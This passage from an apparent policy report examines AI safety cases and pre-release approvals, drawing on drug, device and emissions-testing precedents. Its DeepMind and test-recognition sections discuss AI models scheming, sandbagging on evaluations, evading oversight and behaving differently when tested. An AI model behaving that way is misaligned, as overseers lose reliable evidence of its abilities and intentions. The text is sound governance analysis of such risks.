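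She also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* notes that this statement drew particular attention in the American debate after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation and Britain introduced offshore safety cases because of a terrible accident. Comparing accident rates in the same industry before and after the change would be more informative, though other safety improvements could still distort the result.

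Leveson's point about bias may also apply to regulators. In a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported her view that a safety case leads the regulator to think like the people who wrote it, when the regulator should be challenging them. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who make findings on behalf of American aviation regulators did not then suffer badly from the same bias. That objection was stronger in 2014, before the 737 MAX crashes exposed serious weaknesses in delegated certification. An engineer who had worked on a rail safety case agreed in the same discussion that confirmation bias was a natural human failing, but thought it was prevalent in every kind of regulation.

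Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers produce a safety case only at the end of development. They also point out that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth its cost.

That is a fair reply to anyone who singles out safety cases, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson's explanation of how safety cases mislead is persuasive, and the Nimrod case fits it closely, but neither side has good evidence on how often this happens.

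### DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, though it clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

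The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth here means evading oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. Situational awareness means understanding its own circumstances, such as how people are monitoring it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its performance on test tasks.

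If both branches are correct, the conclusion follows. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out the argument clearly, publishing its tests and listing some reasons the argument might fail. Most public justifications for deploying AI models are much vaguer. But the reviewers found problems with each branch and with the main claim.

The main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but DeepMind did not define severe harm, so nobody can say what would prove the claim wrong. In another paper, its researchers described severe harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

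DeepMind also said the argument covered "internal deployment", which could mean use only within DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Gmail, so a mistake there could do far more damage.

The branch about necessary abilities rests partly on a premise about people. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers looked for counter-examples and settled on two:

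- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

Nobody needed stealth in either case. The staff had access to a powerful system, and the usual controls failed to stop one bad change.

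The CrowdStrike example is a strong objection to the main claim as DeepMind worded it, because a misaligned model with similar access could presumably do similar damage without hiding for long. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Much of DeepMind's text concerns the narrower claim that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Both incidents were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about a plan that has to stay hidden for months. DeepMind could have avoided part of the objection by stating the narrower claim throughout.

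The branch about Gemini's actual abilities depends on tests. Using likelihood ratios, the reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached much the same conclusion about situational awareness.

One reason to doubt a reassuring test result is that the model might have deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind had not ruled this out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the tests detect the ability in 80% of models that have it and don't hide it. If no models hide it and the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If half of the models with the ability would successfully hide it, the chance falls only to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result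 depends on assuming that models don't hide the ability, which the test itself can't check.

The argument also had no firm expiry date. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but this limit was informal and had no measurable conditions attached. That matters because DeepMind was likely to be improving some of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking. These abilities are commercially useful: a model that understands its situation is a better assistant, and planning and creativity help with ordinary work as well as with stealth.

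The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Some gaps, such as the missing description of Google's internal oversight, would be normal in a research paper. But failing to define the harm and giving weak support for the premise about human oversight are flaws in the argument either way.

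### Arguments that begin at deployment

Established industries are supposed to start writing safety cases early in development, so Habli and his co-authors could reject the idea that engineers only write them at the end. But Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, found that AI safety cases often concentrate on the end. Researchers typically take a finished model, test it for dangerous abilities and argue that it is safe to deploy. They give much less attention to earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data or whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning hard to inspect.

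Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they didn't crash during tests. A safety argument that starts at deployment relies largely on the developer not having found problems, so its strength depends almost entirely on how good the search was.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can usually predict how a wing will behave from its design, whereas, as Lee and colleagues explain, developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on testing than those for aircraft do. But a record of early decisions could still help reviewers. For example, a developer that removed data on biological weapons before training would have a reason to expect the model to have less dangerous knowledge,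 and the tests would then check that expectation.

### Greenblatt's objection

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that AI companies should focus on safety cases in what they publish. Greenblatt's *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of defending a model. The pressure to defend it is worse because the company very likely wouldn't stop if the researchers failed to make a good case.

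He prefers risk reports, which would gather the evidence for and against danger without having to conclude that the model is safe. Such a report would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and questions the company lacks the evidence to settle. Outside experts with no conflict of interest would review it and check what the company had redacted.

Greenblatt also considers a serious objection to his proposal. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Weak evidence counts against going ahead if a company must make a case for safety, but may look like a reason to continue if the company only has to report risks. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and go ahead anyway. As a compromise, he suggests putting a safety case inside the risk report, where reviewers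 can criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does what Greenblatt wants, because its authors collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think his real objection is to "paper safety", a fault engineers have criticised for years. This answers his complaint about neglected evidence but not his point about incentives, since a company determined to release a model has as much reason to write a flattering through-life safety case as a flattering last-minute one. The same company could write a flattering risk report, so the choice of format probably matters less than who checks the document and what happens if they reject it.

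### Outside reviews of risk reports

Outside reviews of risk reports have begun. In October 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of a pilot risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, and in March 2026 it reviewed another, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Both reports concerned sabotage, the danger that a model would secretly undermine the people or systems it works with. Barrett and colleagues describe METR's reviews as the closest work to their own, and say one difference is that they had limited contact with DeepMind.

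Closer contact with the company lets reviewers ask for missing evidence and learn how staff actually use a model. It may also make them reluctant to criticize, since they could need the company's cooperation for the next review. Reviewers who rely on published documents are freer to be harsh, but they may spend weeks reconstructing information the company could have given them in an afternoon. Barrett and colleagues, for example, had to build their own account of how the model might cause harm because DeepMind had not published a full one.

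People can also review a published report without an invitation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, reviews a 104-page risk report from Anthropic and objects that it omits several kinds of risk. The commentary suggests adding a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a sentence or two on why the company left each one out. This would take little work, and it would help because readers checking such a long argument can easily forget to ask what it doesn't cover.

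### Remedies

Outside review, the most obvious remedy, failed for the Nimrod because staff at QinetiQ, the independent adviser, didn't read the reports. The DeepMind review is more encouraging. Many of the main concerns emerged when the six reviewers first read the paper separately, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more. A quick reading by several experts may therefore catch much of what a long review would. The full review took about four months of one person's working time, which a company in a hurry to release a model may resist.

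Searching for defeaters gives reviewers a more specific task, because they go through the argument step by step and ask what would break it. But finding defeaters is not enough. DeepMind listed several itself but did not estimate the risks they left or explain why those risks were acceptable. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater that records who found it, why it matters, what the company did about it and when to review it again. They warn that without such records a company could game an audit. It might, for instance, answer a dozen weak objections and never mention the serious one.

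A counter-case goes further: it is a written argument that the system is not safe enough. It follows Leveson's advice that reviewers should try to show that a system is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues wrote three, arguing that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests of behaviour, that it relied too heavily on human oversight, and that testing a product is never enough without checks on the organisation that makes it. Counter-cases are probably the best remedy for confirmation bias, because they make finding flaws somebody's job. The people who write them can become as one-sided as those they criticise, so the decision-maker needs to read both the safety case and the counter-case.

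These remedies improve an argument when it is written, but AI systems change quickly. Lee and colleagues note that many AI products depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice, so the safety case may describe a system that no longer exists. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating in advance which changes, such as a new model version, wider use or a jump in test scores, would void a safety case or require a new assessment. In the drone example, the company could state that its safety case becomes void if it fits different motors or flies above the height at which it measured the wind.

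Such conditions work only if somebody notices when one occurs. An expiry date doesn't depend on that, because the safety case lapses unless the company renews it. This also keeps the burden of proof on the company. The date has to suit the pace of change, since even a four-month limit is too long if the company gives the model new tools after a week. Renewal can also become a formality in which staff just change the date on the previous document. Requiring new tests and a new search for defeaters each time would make that harder, but it would also make renewal slower and more expensive.

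## Approving AI systems: where false assurance could enter

Developers have mostly judged their own safety arguments. A few official approval processes for AI now exist or are on the way, and they differ in who tests the system and who can refuse to approve it.

### Approvals in force and under discussion

An AI program that reads scans or guides a surgeon usually reaches American hospitals through FDA clearance. The maker tests it, and the FDA decides whether it is substantially equivalent to an older device. The agency keeps a public list of AI devices and usually publishes a short summary of each clearance. Under FDA rules, a maker that implies that clearance is official approval has misbranded the device, which is illegal. Few patients would notice the difference between "cleared" and "approved", so the rule probably protects them less than it seems to.

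The EU's AI Act calls its approval procedure conformity assessment. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, the company selling the system will check it against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and attach a CE mark. Notified bodies will check some biometric systems, along with AI in products that already need an outside certifier, such as many medical devices. Many systems will also be listed in a public database. A buyer won't know from the CE mark alone whether an outsider tested the system. These duties have been postponed until at least December 2027.

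The US government tests some frontier models under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency runs the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which describes the framework as "voluntary in form". The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14.

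The developer still formally decides whether to release its model, but it has strong reasons to cooperate because in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a licensing regime. It also reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

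Three proposals in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff announced the newest, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

| Approval or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | In force | The maker | The FDA |
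| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts in 2027 and 2028 | The company, or a notified body for some systems | The company or notified body at first, and national authorities later |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, formally voluntary | Federal agencies | Formally, only the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Licensed verifiers (IVOs) | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Licensed verifiers (IVOs) | The government, whose approval a developer would need first |
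| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act would be the strictest. Its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would take 18 months, by which time developers will probably have released several new generations of models.

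The July text of FRONTIER in the U.S. House of Representatives, which its sponsors have since revised, shows how narrow a blocking power can be. A verifier would assess whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed the risk. If the verifier found a deficiency, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to describe its planned response in writing. The Commerce Secretary could stop the model only if it posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk was imminent.

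A model could therefore fail its assessment and stay in use, unless later regulations prevented this. In practice, regulators of drugs and aircraft often demand more proof to remove a product than to refuse it. FRONTIER's July text would have written a similar difference into law, with the burden on the government from the start. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart".

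The developer would have to publish the verifier's report within 30 days, but could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. The July text banned developers from knowingly giving a false impression in their own transparency reports, but it had no rule on advertising a verifier's findings. Hashim and colleagues mention no such rule in any of the three proposals. American law against deceptive advertising would still apply, but an advertisement can accurately report that a system passed and still leave customers believing that the pass covers much more than it does.

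### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are the only field in which many AI products have already gone through official review. The best count of later recalls is in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale researchers published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. They searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024, and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for devices cleared by similar routes.

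The recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of how the device performed on patients or their data. The FDA often clears devices without such a test. Faults may have been missed because nobody had tried the devices in realistic conditions, as the researchers suggest, but the study observed only an association. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because they hurried products to market, or because more hospitals use their devices and so notice more faults.

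Many AI devices were so new that they could only have had an early recall, which inflates the 43% figure for early recalls. A recall in the first year also means that someone found the fault fairly quickly, so it reflects badly on the testing before clearance but doesn't show that approval delayed discovery. Recall records can't include the faults that nobody has noticed yet, which matter most for false assurance.

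Reuters described a more worrying case in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026). The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI in 2021. Until then the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

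Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. The reports can't settle whether the AI caused harm, because they don't include the number of operations that used the system before and after the change. Both stroke patients have sued, and one lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology.

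### Changes after the test

TruDi was an established product to which the maker added AI. Developers of general-purpose AI routinely make such changes when they retrain models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools. A model that could only write text last month may now be able to send emails and run programs on a company's servers, so it can do far more damage even if its weights are identical to those the reviewers tested.

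Small risks add up when changes are frequent. Suppose a developer updates a product every two weeks, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. Over a year of 26 updates, the chance of at least one such fault is about 23% (1 − 0.99²⁶). With annual reviews, the product's certificate would stay in place throughout that year. With reviews every six months, the chance of a serious fault being introduced before the next review is about 12%.

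*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading "within days or weeks". FRONTIER's July text dealt with this better than most approval systems do. If new information, new abilities or changes to the model led a verifier to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have had seven days to report it. But the duty would have begun only when the verifier reached that conclusion, and a developer could have delayed that conclusion for months by telling the verifier little about small updates.

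### Open-ended uses

The FDA clears a device for a stated use, such as finding signs of stroke on a brain scan. A chatbot has too many uses to state in this way. It may draft a contract for one person, advise another about chest pain and help a third fix a website. A reviewer has to choose a few dangers to test, and customers may assume that the result also covers the dangers that weren't tested.

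The tests under the June order measure cyber capabilities. A model could raise no concerns in those tests and still tell a heart patient to stop taking her pills. FRONTIER would cover more kinds of danger, but only catastrophic ones. Narrow tests are reasonable, because an agency that tried to test everything would test most things badly. False assurance enters when a developer or a journalist shortens "the NSA tested its hacking ability" to "the government tested it".

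Other companies build products on a developer's model, such as hospital software that can order drugs. A review of the model alone would reveal very little about errors in the combined system.

### Secret results

The agencies have good reasons to classify their benchmarks. Published test questions would show attackers what to look for, and a developer could train a model to do well on those questions without making it safer. But secrecy prevents independent researchers from finding mistakes in the test. If a benchmark missed a whole type of attack, only the people who had designed or approved it could notice.

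When a developer launches a model after a government review whose findings are secret, customers don't know whether the officials were satisfied, had doubts or ran out of time. They may well assume from the launch that the model passed.

Agencies could reduce the problem without printing the questions by publishing the date, the version they tested, the type of danger, how much access they had and whether they had unresolved concerns. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for private audits, in which boards and some regulators receive the full report and outsiders receive a summary or redacted version.

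### Volkswagen and products that recognise a test

A product may also behave differently during a test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified a new generation of Volkswagen diesel cars, sold from the 2009 model year, after they passed a laboratory emissions test. In this test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's software used the steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect the test, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

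The EPA could not have detected this by repeating the laboratory test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the boot and drove two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. For more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled nearly 500,000 cars in December 2014 to change their software, but California's regulator retested some and found their emissions were still too high.

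Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. An American emissions certificate covers only one model year, so the company needed a new one to keep selling. If certificates did not expire, the EPA would have had to suspend or revoke one Volkswagen already held, and the company could have demanded a hearing.

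The fraud explains most of the six-year delay, but the certificates probably contributed. American regulators knew manufacturers might cheat this way, because several truck engine makers had settled accusations of using similar software in 1998. They still relied mainly on the laboratory test for new cars. After the fraud was exposed, the EPA told manufacturers to expect additional tests they could not predict.

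Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model could learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to do so, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Surprise tests help less here, because the model may detect the test even if its maker had no warning. The closest equivalent of driving the car on the road is to monitor the model in real use and compare its behaviour with its test results. That has to happen after release or during a limited trial, so a pre-release approval can't include it.

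### Release when the deadline passes

Reviewers may also run out of time, because the June order limits reviews to 30 days. The scheme is voluntary, so the developer does not have to wait for a verdict. Customers could then mistake an unfinished review for a pass.

American drug law once worked in much the same way. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate, and each time she asked for more, the 60 days started again. She was still asking when, in late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Her requests had kept the drug off the American market, but that protection had depended on one reviewer's willingness to keep finding grounds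 for delay. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return it aims to decide most applications by a set date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning.

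These estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the rate for deadline drugs would be about 10% on the central estimate and between 2.6% and 36% across the interval. FDA staff disputed some of the underlying data. Carpenter reached a similar conclusion in a larger study in 2012, and in 2017 Downing and colleagues also counted more safety events among drugs approved close to the deadline.

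The usual explanation is that reviewers approve drugs with questions still unanswered so that they can finish on time. Difficult applications may also take longer and carry more risk, in which case the deadline would be only part of the cause. FDA reviewers can still refuse a drug on the last day, but where products are released automatically once the deadline passes, a dangerous one can get through without reviewers making a bad decision.

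Deadlines are still useful, because an agency with none can delay a good product indefinitely and face no consequences. A better rule for AI would let reviewers extend the deadline once if they publish their reason, and would require any developer that releases a model before the review is finished to say so.

### Narrower and shorter approvals

The most basic way to make an approval harder to read too much into is to approve a particular version, with particular tools, for a particular use. A developer that updates its product every two weeks can't seek a new approval each time, so someone has to decide which changes require one. The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, changes within it need no new clearance. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the company and its assessors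 planned for at the start. Planning changes in advance works well for retraining a program that reads X-rays, but it would be harder for a general-purpose model, whose developer often discovers new abilities only after training.

Publishing a list of what the reviewers did not test would address open-ended use. Schwartz and Woloshin's trial of drug explanations suggests that a few plain sentences can correct some people's beliefs about approval, though the experiment on sycophantic AI suggests that people may go on relying on a system after a warning. A complete list is impossible, so it should concentrate on uses that customers are likely to try. FRONTIER's July text made a good start, as it would have required verifiers to describe the limits of their methods and access. The building inspector at Grenfell may have read only the certificate's first page, so it would also help to put those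 limits at the top of the report, where a hurried buyer would see them.

Limits on advertising could also help and would cost less. A regulator could require any advertisement that mentions a pass to state the version, the date and the danger tested, with the list of exclusions beside the claim. Cigarette companies printed official tar figures for decades without the FTC's caution that the test did not measure what people inhaled. Because American courts protect truthful advertising, a requirement to add facts is easier to defend than a complete ban on mentioning a pass, which might not survive a challenge. The rule wouldn't bind journalists or customers, who could still present a narrow test as a general endorsement.

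An approval that expires gives the approver leverage over a company that stops cooperating, as Volkswagen found. Under the AI Act, however, a notified body's certificate can last four or five years, depending on the system. AI can change a lot in four years, so much of the protection will come from the separate rule requiring a new assessment after a substantial change. FRONTIER's six-monthly reports would suit the pace of change better, if someone could act on a bad one.

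### AI Assurance Levels

Approvals also differ in how much the reviewer had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its computers, security and decision-making. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

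AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the leading developers, the paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal. AAL-2 involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Findings at every level should list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when any of them fails.

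A published level would have been useful for PIP's breast implants. TÜV's audits depended so much on the company's honesty that they would have ranked near the bottom of such a scale, and surgeons who knew this might have trusted the CE mark less.

But the levels measure confidence in an audit, not the safety of the system. An auditor could conclude at AAL-2 that a company's precautions were poor. Customers might still take "AAL-2" for a safety grade, especially if the company advertised it prominently, so any rule on advertising should require companies to state the auditor's finding alongside the level. Even AAL-4 would address only deception by the company, and an honest developer may not know that its model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

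### The case for and against approval before release

The best argument against requiring approval now is that nobody knows how to do the tests well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". An official pass on a test that can't detect the danger would only create false assurance. Approval can also delay useful products, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. A review that begins just before release comes too late to prevent any harm the model causes while its developer uses it internally.

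Supporters of mandatory review reply that without an official source of assurance, people will rely on the seller's. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations argued that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent evaluation before models are deployed inside or outside companies.

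The history of drugs supports requiring safety checks before sale. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibiotic in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and sold it as a medicine. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested whether the mixture was toxic, and no law required it to. A crude check on animals would have caught the problem. Congress responded by passing the 1938 act. Its 60-day rule was a serious flaw, but the act was still much better than requiring no safety tests at all.

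An imperfect test is worth requiring if it catches some dangerous systems and people don't relax too much when a system passes. Tests of cyber capabilities probably meet that standard already, because agencies can give a model realistic tasks and measure the results. For dangers such as a model hiding its intentions, a pass would be weak evidence of safety, and official approval could do more harm than good. Governments could still require these tests and publish the findings without declaring that a model had passed. They would lose the simplicity of a yes or no, but could still block a model if the findings were bad enough.

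## How approvals are withdrawn, and how fast

Regulators who come to doubt an approved product can respond in several ways, and their choice affects how long people stay exposed to it. A warning tells users about a danger but leaves the approval in place. A restriction narrows the approval, for example to patients who have no other treatment. Suspension stops an approval temporarily, and revocation ends it. In a recall, the company collects, repairs or relabels the units themselves, and the approval often stays in place. Some approvals also expire unless the company renews them. "Withdrawal" covers both revocation and a company's own decision to stop selling.

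The rules vary between products and countries, but the usual pattern is this:

| Measure | Who has to show what | Does use continue during an appeal? | Units already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The regulator needs good reason to suspect a danger, not proof | Yes | Stay in use |
| Restriction | The regulator shows that some uses are no longer justified | Usually, until the decision is final | Stay in use for the remaining purposes |
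| Suspension | The regulator shows a likely danger, and the company then has to remove the doubt | Usually not | Aircraft stay on the ground, but patients may get time to switch drugs |
| Revocation | The regulator proves the legal grounds, often at a hearing | Usually, unless the regulator has also suspended the approval | New sales stop, but stock in homes and clinics may remain |
| Recall | The company usually decides, and a regulator that orders one has to show a serious danger | Usually not, if the regulator ordered it | The company collects or corrects them |
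| Expiry unless renewed | The company shows that the product still meets the standard | Often, while the regulator considers the renewal | Users often get a period to finish their stock |

A company can usually keep selling its product while it contests a revocation, so it gains from delay. Under a suspension, it loses sales while the dispute lasts and has a reason to produce its evidence quickly. Changing a label, as the FDA did when it removed OxyContin's claim about abuse, leaves the drug available but protects only people whose doctors notice the change.

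### The record for medicines

The broadest study of withdrawn medicines, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), covers products that companies or regulators withdrew because of suspected adverse reactions. It draws on World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals. It excludes herbal and over-the-counter products, and drugs that companies dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each of the 462 products, the researchers looked for the earliest published report of the reaction.

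The median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and the middle half of the products took between one and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Doctors reported reactions to newer drugs sooner after launch, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently get shorter.

Withdrawals since 1985 look faster, with over 80% coming within five years of the first report. Part of that improvement may only reflect the study's 2014 cutoff. A drug launched in 2005 was included only if it had been withdrawn by then, so the slowest withdrawals of recent drugs are missing.

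Some of the six-year delay is unavoidable, because a first report may be one doctor's description of one patient. But the wait often did not produce proof, and case reports were still the best evidence available for 71% of the products when regulators and companies withdrew them. Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that researchers often fail to follow up such reports with formal studies.

The study covers only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how long regulators generally take to deal with reports. Milder measures may come faster, as most FDA warnings did in the selected group of very serious reactions described earlier.

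Withdrawals varied widely between countries. Of the 462 products, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. In Europe, 309 were withdrawn in at least one country, compared with 63 in Africa, where delays also tended to be longer. Many African regulators lack the staff and systems to monitor drugs. But the study had no data on where each drug had been approved, and a country can't withdraw a drug it never allowed. The study also can't show whether the 179 single-country withdrawals were false alarms or responses to dangers that other countries neglected.

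### Makena and accelerated approval

Doctors gave Makena, a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone, to pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 under its accelerated pathway because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. This result was a stand-in for the real aim of healthier babies, which the trial was not designed to test. The FDA therefore required a second trial.

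The second trial was nearly four times as large, and its results came out in 2019. In that trial, Makena reduced neither early births nor illness and death among newborns. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw the approval, and the company asked for a hearing.

According to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), the FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it, while the two sides argued over documents, questions and procedure. At the hearing in October 2022, Covis, which by then owned the drug, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit. But it argued that this trial did not overturn the first result, because it had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. FDA staff had looked for a group of women in the trial who benefited and found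 none. The outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed the benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective.

In March 2023 Covis offered to stop selling Makena and asked for time to let patients finish their 21-week course, according to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023). The FDA refused and ended the approval on 6 April, effective immediately. It did not order a recall, though it acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation, and it told patients with questions to ask their healthcare provider.

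The company kept its approval for 30 months after the FDA proposed to end it, although nobody at the hearing disputed that the required trial had failed. Women who took Makena in those months risked side effects such as blood clots and depression for a benefit that the larger trial had not found. Fortune (2023) called this the first time the FDA had forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. In 2011 the agency had revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

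### What the 2022 law changed

Congress rewrote the procedure in December 2022. The new law did not apply to Makena, because that case was already under way.

The FDA must still explain its proposal to withdraw an approval, invite public comment, and offer the company a meeting and a written appeal. It no longer needs to hold a full hearing, and it must consult outside advisers only if the company asks and they have not already considered the matter. The official who decides the appeal must not have taken part in the proposal or work under anyone who did. The FDA can also require the confirming trial to be under way before it approves a drug, according to its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*. If the company does not pursue the trial diligently, the FDA has separate grounds for withdrawal, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*.

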